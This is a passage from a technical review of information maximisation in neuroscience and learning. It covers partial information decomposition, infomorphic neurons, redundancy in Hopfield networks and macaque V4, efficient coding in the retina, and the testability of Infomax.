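The quantity I(Y;F;C) can be negative, which is awkward for an amount of shared information. Let F and C be independent fair bits, and let Y be their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Neither input alone gives any information about Y, so I(Y;F) is zero. Once C is known, Y determines F exactly, so I(Y;F|C) is 1 and I(Y;F;C) is −1.

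Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, separates the kinds of information that this total mixes. It splits what two inputs reveal about an output into a part unique to each input (U_F and U_C), a redundant part R that either input provides, and a synergistic part S that only the two together provide:

I(Y;F,C) = U_F + U_C + R + S

I(Y;F) = U_F + R

I(Y;C) = U_C + R.

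If no part can be negative, these equations are enough to classify simple cases:

| Output Y | I(Y;F) | I(Y;C) | I(Y;F,C) | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of F, with C independent | 1 | 0 | 1 | Unique to F |
| Copy of F, with C identical to F | 1 | 1 | 1 | Redundant |
| XOR of independent F and C | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergistic |
| AND of independent F and C | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | Depends on the definition |

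The equations also show that I(Y;F;C) equals R − S. Coherent Infomax therefore rewards redundancy and penalises synergy with equal weight, so a score of zero could mean that a unit has neither, or large but equal amounts of both.

For the AND unit, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, the decomposition has four unknown parts but only three equations, so the redundancy R could be anything from 0 to 0.31 bits. Calculating R requires a definition of redundancy, and researchers have proposed many, some with incompatible properties. Wibral, Priesemann and colleagues (2015), in *Partial Information Decomposition as a Unified Approach*, report that three well-known definitions all give the AND unit 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy. Although the inputs are independent, they share information about the output because a 0 on either input rules out an output of 1.

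Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning*, needed a definition that changes smoothly with the probabilities, so that a learning rule could follow its gradient. Their measure of redundancy is the average of

log₂[P(y | F = f or C = c)/P(y)],

which compares the output's probability before and after someone learns that at least one of the inputs has its current value. This measure gives the AND unit only 0.12 bits of redundancy. It also allows negative parts. For XOR, the redundancy is −0.58 bits, each input has 0.58 bits of unique information, and the synergy is 0.42. An instruction to maximise redundancy can therefore mean different things under different definitions.

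### Infomorphic neurons

Wibral and colleagues had proposed giving each part of the decomposition its own weight in a neuron's goal:

G = γ₁U_F + γ₂U_C + γ₃R + γ₄S + γ₅H(Y|F,C).

Makkeh and colleagues turned this into a working model, which they call the infomorphic neuron. It learns as follows:

1. Add up the feedforward inputs and the context inputs separately, each with its own weights.
2. Combine the two sums into a firing probability, and output +1 or −1 at random with that probability.
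3. After a batch of examples, sort each sum into a few levels and count how often each combination of levels and output occurred.
4. Calculate the parts of the information from these counts, and multiply them by the chosen weights to get G.
5. Change the synaptic weights in the direction that increases G.

In the last step, each synapse changes by an average of its own input multiplied by a factor that it shares with the unit's other synapses of the same kind. This resembles a Hebbian rule, but the shared factor is a problem because it depends on the whole table of counts.

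Changing the goal alone made these neurons learn quite different things. In one experiment, ten neurons received images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, and each received the label for one digit as context. With a goal made up mostly of redundancy, they classified 89.7% of new images correctly, compared with 91.9% for logistic regression. They could not have beaten it, because without the label each neuron's response reduces to the logistic regression formula.

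In another experiment, eight neurons received images in which each of eight bars appeared half the time, and each neuron's context was the activity of the other seven. Makkeh and colleagues rewarded only the unique information from the image. Nearly every neuron learned a different bar, and together they conveyed almost all of the 8 bits. When two neurons did learn the same bar, the duplication showed up as high redundancy and low unique information, which is a practical advantage of a goal with separate parts.

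Two inputs are not enough for a hidden layer, because neurons that all receive the full label and maximise redundancy with it tend to learn the same thing. In *What Should a Neuron Aim For?*, Schneider, Neuhaus and colleagues (2024) therefore added a third input, from other neurons in the same layer. Each hidden neuron has a feedforward sum F from the image, a context sum C from the label and a lateral sum L. The label and lateral inputs adjust the response only slightly, so the network behaves much the same when the label is missing at test time. Because the lateral inputs depend on the neurons' own outputs, the network has to process each image twice.

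With three inputs, the decomposition has 18 parts plus the noise entropy. Schneider and colleagues sorted each sum into 20 levels, so one neuron's table of counts has up to 16,000 entries (20 × 20 × 20 × 2). Their hand-made goal maximises one part, the information that the image and the label both provide but the other neurons do not. They then ran six searches of 1,000 trials each to look for better weights for all 19 terms.

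| Images | Hidden units | Goal or method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | Hand-made goal | 92.8 |
| MNIST | 100 | Optimised goal | 94.9 |
| MNIST | 2,000 | Optimised goal, at most 100 lateral connections per unit | 97.5 |
| MNIST | 2,000 | Backpropagation | 98.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | Goal optimised for MNIST | 41.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | Goal optimised for CIFAR-10 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | Backpropagation | 42.2 |

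The limit on lateral connections matters in large layers. When every neuron received input from all the others, accuracy peaked at 500 units and fell in larger layers, because what each neuron represented no longer stabilised.

Only four of the 19 terms were critical for MNIST. The optimised goal strongly rewards the part used in the hand-made goal and strongly penalises information that other neurons already carry but the label does not. It also discourages some kinds of synergy and, more surprisingly, slightly rewards label information that other neurons already carry. For CIFAR-10, this redundant label information was one of the two most important terms. Linsker's linear networks also benefited from redundancy when noise was high. Infomorphic neurons fire at random, so a similar trade-off may be at work, though nobody has tested this.

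These results are good for a rule in which no error signal passes between layers, but the tasks are small. Matching backpropagation on CIFAR-10 at 42% accuracy means little, because Mansur and Zylberberg's much larger convolutional networks reached 78%. The single hidden layer of 100 units is probably the main limit on accuracy, whatever the learning rule. In preliminary tests, deeper infomorphic networks did as well as those with one hidden layer, or only slightly better.

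Although each neuron learns locally, the optimised goals came from a search that scored each trial by the accuracy of the whole network. Most of the experiments also gave every hidden neuron the correct label. Replacing the label with feedback from the output layer lowered accuracy in layers of 100 units, but larger layers still performed well.

The method has a more basic problem as a model of the brain, because a real neuron would have to store the table of counts and calculate gradients from it. Schneider and colleagues consider these gradients "almost certainly too complex" for biology. They suggest that real neurons might optimise similar objectives through simpler rules, which have yet to be found.

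### Storing memories by maximising redundancy

A Hopfield network stores patterns of +1s and −1s in the connections between its neurons. At each step, every neuron adds up its weighted inputs from the others and takes the sign of the total. A stored pattern should stay unchanged, and a slightly damaged copy should turn back into the original. The classical Hebbian rule sets each weight by adding up the products of the two neurons' values over all the patterns. It can store about 0.14 random patterns per neuron, while the theoretical maximum is 2.

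Blümel, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks*, first analysed networks that had learned with the Hebbian rule. They compared each neuron's output with its input from the other neurons (the recurrent input) and with the correct value in the stored pattern (the target). Below the network's capacity, most of the information in the output was redundant between the recurrent input and the target. Above capacity, redundancy fell and the output increasingly reflected information in the recurrent input that was unrelated to the target.

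They then trained networks of 100 infomorphic neurons to maximise redundancy directly, and compared this with several other goals:

| What each neuron maximises | Patterns stored per neuron |
|---|---|
| Information about the recurrent input | None |
| Redundancy minus synergy | None |
| Information about the recurrent input and target together | 0.85 |
| Redundancy between the recurrent input and target | 1.59 |
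| Information about the target | 1.62 |
| Two optimised mixtures | 1.68 and 1.70 |

The first goal, plain Infomax, fails because an output can depend perfectly on the recurrent input without matching the stored pattern. The second, the basic goal of coherent Infomax, differs from the successful redundancy goal only in penalising synergy. Its failure here does not show that coherent Infomax fails in general, since Kay and Phillips designed it for units with a different response curve and a different kind of context.

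Blümel and colleagues conclude that redundancy underlies this kind of memory. Their results also support a simpler account, because maximising ordinary mutual information with the target worked at least as well and needs no decomposition. They reply that this goal succeeds only while it also raises redundancy, which did fall once the network passed its capacity. But in one of the two best mixtures, information unique to the target had nearly twice the weight of redundancy. The successful goals all reward each neuron for matching its target.

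The tests of capacity began with the network in the stored pattern, so a capacity of 1.59 means that the patterns stayed in place. A useful memory must also recover patterns from damaged cues, and above about 0.8 patterns per neuron this ability had almost disappeared for every method compared.

### Information about categories

When the relevant variable is a category, a very common training method already maximises information about it. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, analyse the cross-entropy loss, which penalises a network for giving the correct category a low probability. Averaged over all inputs, it can be written as

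H(C|Y) + ⟨D(P(C|Y)‖g(C|Y))⟩,

where C is the category, Y is the activity of the last hidden layer, and g is the network's estimate of each category's probability. The second term is zero when the readout makes the best use of that activity. Since H(C) is fixed, reducing the first term means increasing I(C;Y). In terms of the information bottleneck, this is the limit of very large β, where irrelevant information carries no penalty.

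The result also predicts where a network should be most sensitive. Laughlin's response curve is steepest where inputs are most common. For categories, when noise is low, the hidden activity should change fastest where a small change in the input most affects the category's probability. If a single feature x separates two categories and P(x) is the probability of the first, the relevant measure is the Fisher information

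P′(x)²/(P(x)[1 − P(x)]).

For two Gaussian categories with the same spread, this is 25 times greater at the boundary, where the categories are equally likely, than where one is 99% certain. A trained network should therefore spread out inputs near the boundary and compress those well inside a category. People also tell two stimuli apart more easily when a category boundary lies between them.

If the categories have different spreads, the peak lies near the boundary instead of exactly on it. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal found that the network's sensitivity matched that of the categories, as predicted, in simple examples and on MNIST. Their theory describes what a network should learn from the full distribution of inputs, but it does not provide a local rule for learning it, and they trained their networks in the usual way.

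### Compact codes from constrained Hebbian learning

Some local rules may discard irrelevant information without a signal that marks what is relevant. Stricker, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2024), in *Energy-Efficient Information Representation in MNIST Classification Using Biologically Inspired Learning*, trained a hidden layer with a competitive Hebbian rule that leaves many synapses silent. With 200 hidden units, the layer kept about 373 bits about each image, compared with 519 for backpropagation, and stored over 100 times as much information per active synapse. The Hebbian network was less accurate, at 95.6% against 99.2%, and its accuracy fell to 64.3% with ten hidden units. Both networks kept far more information than the task needed, since telling apart the digits 1, 2 and 6 takes at most 1.6 bits.

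Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026), in *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints*, tested a similar rule on three collections of video clips with sound. They used fixed, pretrained networks to turn each clip into a list of features, and trained further layers on these with

Δw_ij = ηy_i(x_j − Σ_k y_k w_kj).

This is Sanger's rule without the ordering of the units. Inoue and colleagues also kept all weights and outputs non-negative. After training, they froze these layers and fitted an information bottleneck on top, which they used only to estimate how many bits the code retained for each bit of information about the category.

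On average, sparse networks trained with backpropagation retained 5.37 times as much information per relevant bit as the Hebbian networks. Networks trained with a more local alternative, which gives each layer its own target activity, retained 6.73 times as much. The Hebbian rule was not consistently more accurate. With five hidden layers, it reached 56.9% accuracy on the largest collection, compared with 59.1% for sparse backpropagation, and 58.9% on the smallest, compared with 54.2%.

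The constraint against negative weights may partly explain why the Hebbian networks retained so little information. When Inoue and colleagues applied it to networks with one hidden layer trained by backpropagation, these retained about as little. The Hebbian rule had a clearer advantage in deeper networks, where backpropagation under the same constraint did no better than chance without extra stabilising measures.

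They describe their rule as strictly local, but the sum in it has the same weight transport problem as the natural gradient rule for independent component analysis. They suggest that the sending neuron's cell body could calculate this sum and broadcast it to all the neuron's outgoing synapses, but the receiving units' activity would still have to get back to that cell body.

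## Where information maximisation fails to describe network computation

Suppose a unit receives eleven independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and one of them is the label that the rest of the network needs. The unit's one-bit output carries at most one bit of information about the input. It reaches this maximum by copying any of the eleven bits, but it gives no information about the label if it copies one of the other ten. Infomax does not favour the label, because any rule that outputs 1 for exactly half of the 2,048 possible inputs reaches the same maximum.

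One reply is that a neuron cannot transmit any useful feature without transmitting some minimum number of bits about it, as Młynarski (2025) points out in *Origins and objectives of computational diversity in sensory populations*. If an animal needs to anticipate events, for example, its retina should transmit the bits that best predict them, and Młynarski cites evidence that retinal cells do this efficiently for moving bars. In the eleven-bit example, a unit that maximised information about the label would copy the label. But this objective differs from Linsker's, and the unit would need a signal that identified the label.

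Another reply, which Virgili and Marre (2025) make in *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, is that maximising information about everything can be a good approximation for a neuron with many uses. Suppose eleven tasks are equally common and each requires a different bit. A layer with five one-bit outputs does best by carrying any five of these bits, which is also the Infomax solution. But if one task comes up 90% of the time, one of the outputs should carry that task's bit, and Infomax does not require this.

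Even when the whole input matters, more information does not always improve performance. In *Bayesian efficient coding*, Park and Pillow (2026) compare two students taking a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. One student can always rule out two wrong options and guesses between the other two, which gives 1 bit of information per question and a score of 50%. The other picks the right answer 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. This student scores 80% with only 0.96 bits per question.

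In information theory, a sender can turn nearly all the available bits into reliable answers by encoding many messages together in a long block. But the receiver then has to wait for the whole block, and Barlow pointed out in 2001 that such delays would be dangerous for an animal.

### Information in an unusable form

A network can also keep the label but scramble it. Let the first output be 1 if an odd number of the eleven inputs are 1, and let the other ten outputs copy the ten inputs that are not the label. This code is reversible and its outputs are independent, so it carries all 11 bits with no redundancy. However, the label is now 1 exactly when an odd number of the outputs are 1, and any ten of the outputs give no information about it. A unit that compares a weighted sum of the outputs with a threshold can compute the label correctly at most 62% of the time. If one output had copied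 the label, the unit could compute it without error.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish between carrying information, carrying useful information, having it in a usable format, and using it. Their example of useful information in an unusable format is the output of the retina, which contains the identity of an object but not in a way that a linear reader can extract. The features from Tschannen and colleagues' invertible encoders could have the same problem.

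Real layers can only perform simple operations, which may rule out the worst scrambling. A single layer of threshold units, for instance, could not compute the first output in the example above. But Infomax also does not reward unscrambling. By the data-processing inequality, a later layer that makes an object's identity easy to read carries no more information than the layer before it. Counting only the information that a linear decoder can extract would reward unscrambling, but that would be a new objective.

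A network that answers with the label must also discard the other ten bits at some point. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues recorded from the prefrontal cortex of macaques learning an exclusive-or rule, in which the answer depends on a combination of two features. Early in learning, the neurons responded to random mixtures of features, which could support many different rules. With practice, their activity varied along fewer dimensions and became selective for the rule. Infomax could still describe the sensory areas that supply such a network, but not this step. Barlow complained that people often confuse selecting what matters, which loses information, with removing redundancy, which need not.

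### Why Barlow gave up compression

Barlow's 2001 revision of the redundancy hypothesis also depended on how the brain uses information. An animal that learns which events lead to food needs to estimate how often each event occurs. In a compact code, 11 units can distinguish 2,048 events, but each unit is active for half of them, so its activity mixes the count for any one event with the counts for 1,023 others. The brain could correct the average error, but the other events would still make the estimate more variable and learning less reliable. In a simple model, Gardner-Medwin and Barlow found that reliable counting takes about as many units as there are events, or about 2,000 units here instead of 11.

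This could help explain why the cortex has so many neurons. Barlow had hoped to reconcile their number with the original hypothesis by assuming that most of them hardly ever fire, but he found no convincing evidence for this.

In Barlow's revised view, the brain should make redundancy explicit instead of removing it. If units are active independently, the brain can estimate how often two features occur together by multiplying their individual frequencies. It could then use these probabilities in Bayes' rule to judge which hypotheses about the world are likely. Much of this is compatible with Infomax under an energy budget, which also favours units that are rarely active. But Infomax does not reward a code for using different units for different events. Barlow notes that negative correlations between units would reduce the overlap between the sets of units that represent different events and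 make counting those events more accurate, even though they increase Shannon redundancy.

### Units that duplicate each other

If two units copy the same input bit, each has the maximum output entropy of one bit and carries one bit about the input. Together they carry only one bit, whereas two units that copied different bits would carry two. A rule that considers each unit separately, as most rules for intrinsic plasticity do, cannot detect the duplication. The rules of Linsker and of Bell and Sejnowski avoid duplication by maximising the information in the whole layer, but this requires signals from other units.

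With noise, duplicating a bit reduces the information about the input as a whole but can increase the information about the label. Suppose noise flips each output one time in ten:

| What the two units copy | Information about the whole input (bits) | Information about the label (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The label and another bit | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| The label, twice | 0.74 | 0.74 |

An animal that has learned which feature matters may therefore benefit from redundancy that would be wasteful if every feature mattered equally.

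Correlated outputs can also be best when every feature matters, if large errors are especially harmful. Suppose one code leaves uncertainties (standard deviations) of 1 and 10 about two features, and another leaves 5 about each. For Gaussian signals, Infomax minimises the product of the uncertainties, so it selects the uneven code (10 against 25), whereas minimising the sum of their squares selects the even one (50 against 101).

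Park and Pillow derived the best linear codes for penalties that raise the uncertainties to different powers. In one example, the two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, as does the noise. Infomax removes the correlation from the outputs, while penalising the squared uncertainties preserves it. By their formula, penalising the fourth power increases it to 0.96.

### Redundancy in monkeys learning a task

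In *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning reduces redundancy in the brain. They recorded from V4, an intermediate area of the visual cortex, while two macaques each learned two tasks over several weeks. One task was to tell horizontal patterns from vertical ones, and the other was to tell the two diagonals apart. Each stimulus was a 1.6-second sequence of noisy images in which one orientation was stronger than the others.

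Liu and colleagues measured linear Fisher information, which indicates how well a weighted sum of the neurons' spike counts can detect a small change in the stimulus:

I = dᵀS⁻¹d.

Here d lists how much each neuron's average spike count changes per unit change in the stimulus, and S is the covariance of the variation between trials. Shuffling the trials separately for each neuron removes the correlations between neurons but leaves each neuron's own responses unchanged. The redundancy is the information in the shuffled data minus the information in the real data.

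Weak correlations can produce a lot of redundancy. If N neurons respond identically to the stimulus and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the redundant share of the information is

(N − 1)ρ/[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With 17 neurons, a correlation of about 0.06 makes half of the information redundant.

In all four learning periods, redundancy began near zero and rose as the monkeys improved, until the recorded neurons shared about half of each neuron's information. Redundancy measured while the monkeys passively viewed similar stimuli at the end of each session did not rise consistently. After learning, redundancy was significantly higher during the task than during passive viewing in three of the four periods. Both measurements came from the same neurons on the same day, so permanent changes in the pathway from the eye are unlikely to explain the difference.

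The proposed explanation is that sensory neurons represent Bayesian beliefs about the world, which combine current evidence with expectations. In these tasks, the orientation in one part of the image predicted the orientation elsewhere, and early images predicted later ones. Once a monkey has learned this, feedback from other areas can pass the evidence around, so each neuron's response also reflects what other neurons have received. Each neuron then carries more information, but much of it is shared with other neurons. Under this explanation, redundancy should also grow during a trial as evidence accumulates. Redundancy grew this way in three of the four periods, and in the fourth it rose within the first 450 milliseconds.

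Liu and colleagues simulated this process with 256 model neurons. Learning increased the information in small subsets of the neurons but reduced it in the whole population, because feedback cannot create information about the stimulus. An area that reads only a few of the neurons would still benefit.

The results count against the view that learning makes sensory codes less redundant. The team's conference abstract, *Task learning increases information redundancy of population responses in macaque V4* (2025), lists information maximisation among the ideas behind that view. But Infomax maximises the joint information, and reducing redundancy increases this only if the information in each neuron stays about the same. With learning, the information per neuron rose in all four periods, and the joint information in the recorded neurons rose significantly in three. The exception was one monkey's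 diagonal task, which that monkey seemed to treat as detecting a single orientation.

The result would be much stronger evidence against Infomax if the whole of V4 lost information about the orientation, as the model population did. Whether it did is unknown, because the main analyses of the recordings used only 17 to 55 units at a time. Even if it did, a defender of Infomax could argue that each downstream area receives input from only a small part of V4, so sharing information across V4 maximises what each area receives. Tracing the connections could test this.

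Linear Fisher information is also much narrower than the mutual information in Infomax. It measures how well a linear decoder can detect one kind of change and leaves out everything else that V4 neurons represent, such as shape.

Neurons can be redundant by one of these measures but not the other. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, estimated how much information neurons in a mouse's visual cortex carried about which of 32 gratings it was viewing, assuming that the neurons vary independently once the grating is known. On average, 63 neurons provided half of the 5 bits needed to identify the grating, and it took another 550 to provide nearly all the rest. Most of the information in the later neurons therefore duplicated what the earlier ones carried, yet Liu and colleagues' measure would give these neurons a redundancy of zero, because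 their noise is assumed to be uncorrelated.

The Bayesian account also needs further tests. Liu and colleagues note that redundancy might also make signals easier to read or speed up learning, and that connections within V4 could spread information, as feedback could. Changing only an animal's expectations would test the account more directly than teaching it a task, which changes several things at once. *An Information-Theoretic Framework For Optimizing Experimental Design To Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes* (2026) explains that expectations should alter responses in early sensory areas if these areas represent complete beliefs, but not if they represent only the evidence and later areas combine it with expectations.

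### What efficient coding leaves out of the retina

The retina is a favourable case for the theory, because around 100 million photoreceptors send their signals through only about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Models that maximise information while using few spikes predict several features of these cells, including their division into ON and OFF types. Suppose a contrast is spread evenly between −1 and 1. A single cell cannot fire at a negative rate, so it would need a baseline rate of 1, which would also be its average rate. An ON cell and an OFF cell that each signal half of the range would have a combined average rate of only 0.5. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) shows that this division is best for dense codes like the retina's but not for the sparse codes of the cortex.

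Ganglion cells of each type cover the retina in a regular grid called a mosaic. According to Virgili and Marre, efficient coding explains why the centres of ON and OFF receptive fields lie farther apart than they would by chance, and why OFF cells are often smaller and more numerous. Młynarski describes a 2023 recording of thousands of ganglion cells that also fits the theory. Cells receiving light from the dim ground had weak, diffuse surrounds, while those receiving light from the sky had strong, sharp ones.

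The theory explains much less about the variety of ganglion cells. There are at least 32 types in the mouse and between 23 and 32 in the macaque. Efficient coding accounts for ON and OFF cells, the division between cells with brief and sustained responses, and some of the ways cells adapt over time, but not for the full range of types. Most of its models pass a weighted sum of the light through a single response curve, but ganglion cells can respond to details finer than the centre of their receptive field, and predicting their responses to natural films seems to require networks with at least three layers. Virgili and Marre suggest that simple models miss many types because cells with different nonlinear responses can look alike in a nearly linear model.

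Information maximisation also ignores behaviour, which may be a more serious omission. A unit that detects a predator present in one moment out of 10,000 carries at most 0.0015 bits per moment. A unit that signals whether the scene is brighter than usual can carry nearly 700 times as much, even though missing the predator could be fatal. A theory that assigned one behaviour to each cell type would also be wrong, because at least two types of ganglion cell contribute to a mouse's escape from looming shapes, and one of them also responds when an image recurs after an eye movement.

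A theory's failure to predict something is weaker evidence against it than a false prediction, and better models might supply some of the missing predictions. Optimising a whole population together can make cells specialise even if they share one objective. But nonlinear models have many parameters, and very different parameter values may work equally well.

Virgili and Marre propose using objectives based on particular behaviours and counting everything irrelevant to the behaviour as noise. By that definition, signals can be noisy even in daylight, which changes the best code. They expect general information maximisation to remain a good approximation for primate midget and parasol cells, which serve many behaviours, but not for more specialised cell types.

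### Can a constraint always save the principle?

A defender of Infomax can explain almost any misfit by adding a constraint, because every distribution has the highest entropy under some constraint. Similarly, a researcher can make any network code optimal, even one that carries less information than it could, by giving every more informative code a penalty slightly larger than its advantage. If researchers can choose constraints in this way, no experiment can refute Infomax. It becomes testable when they fix the constraint independently, for example by measuring a neuron's noise or energy use, or when a constraint fitted in one experiment predicts the results of another.

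Laughlin's recordings from the fly's eye, long regarded as a success for Infomax, now provide an example. Park and Pillow reanalysed them and found a better match for a cell that minimises the average square root of the error in reconstructing the contrast. The typical mismatch fell from about 5% of the response range to 1.5%. For finely graded, noiseless responses, minimising the average error raised to the power a makes the slope of the best response curve proportional to

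p_X(x)^(1/(1+a)).

Infomax corresponds to a = 0. When a is ½, the exponent falls from 1 to ⅔, so the curve is less steep around common contrasts and the cell gives intermediate responses more often than extreme ones.

The comparison uses ten data points read from a published graph, and Park and Pillow chose the best of several values of a, whereas Infomax had no parameter to adjust. But the improvement is large, and they cite separate work by Schaffner and colleagues, who arrived at the same loss by maximising an animal's reward in repeated choices between two options.

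Infomax could produce a similar curve if some of the noise entered with the stimulus, since such noise also makes the best curve less steep around common contrasts. Measuring the noise in the fly's photoreceptors under the same lighting would test this explanation, whereas choosing the amount of noise that best fits Laughlin's data would not. The explanation would fail if the measured noise were too low.

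The rival theory is just as flexible. For H1, a motion-sensitive neuron in the same kind of fly, Park and Pillow's best-fitting power was 5.75, or 8.5 if they assumed a different distribution of stimuli. A power that can range from ½ to 8.5 can fit many response curves, and Park and Pillow note that what counts as optimal depends on the loss function.

A match between predicted and observed receptive fields is weak evidence for a theory when many other theories predict the same fields. *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation* reports that the receptive fields a network learns hardly depend on the exact feature distribution the theory assumes. According to *Natural Image Coding in V1* (2008), orientation selectivity in the visual cortex reduces the redundancy of natural images by only about 3%, so redundancy reduction is unlikely to be the main reason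 for it.

*Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems* (Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues, 2021) introduces a way to measure how strongly data support a proposed objective. The method converts the objective U(θ) into a prior probability for a neuron's parameters θ, proportional to e^(βU(θ)). This prior is independent of U when β is zero and concentrates on nearly optimal parameters as β grows. The value of β that best explains the recordings indicates how close to optimal the neuron is, although this estimate depends on the choice of U.

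*Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network* suggests inferring a network's objective from recordings in one situation and using it to predict responses in another. An objective that merely redescribes the original data would predict the new responses poorly, but so could a correct objective if the network had not fully adapted to the new situation.

No general limit on range, energy or noise can make a unit select the relevant information. In the eleven-bit example, copying the label takes the same range and energy as copying any other bit, and noise affects all the copies equally. A constraint can single out the label only if it already contains information about which bit matters, and that information then determines what the unit learns. Infomorphic goals supply this information explicitly, through a second input.
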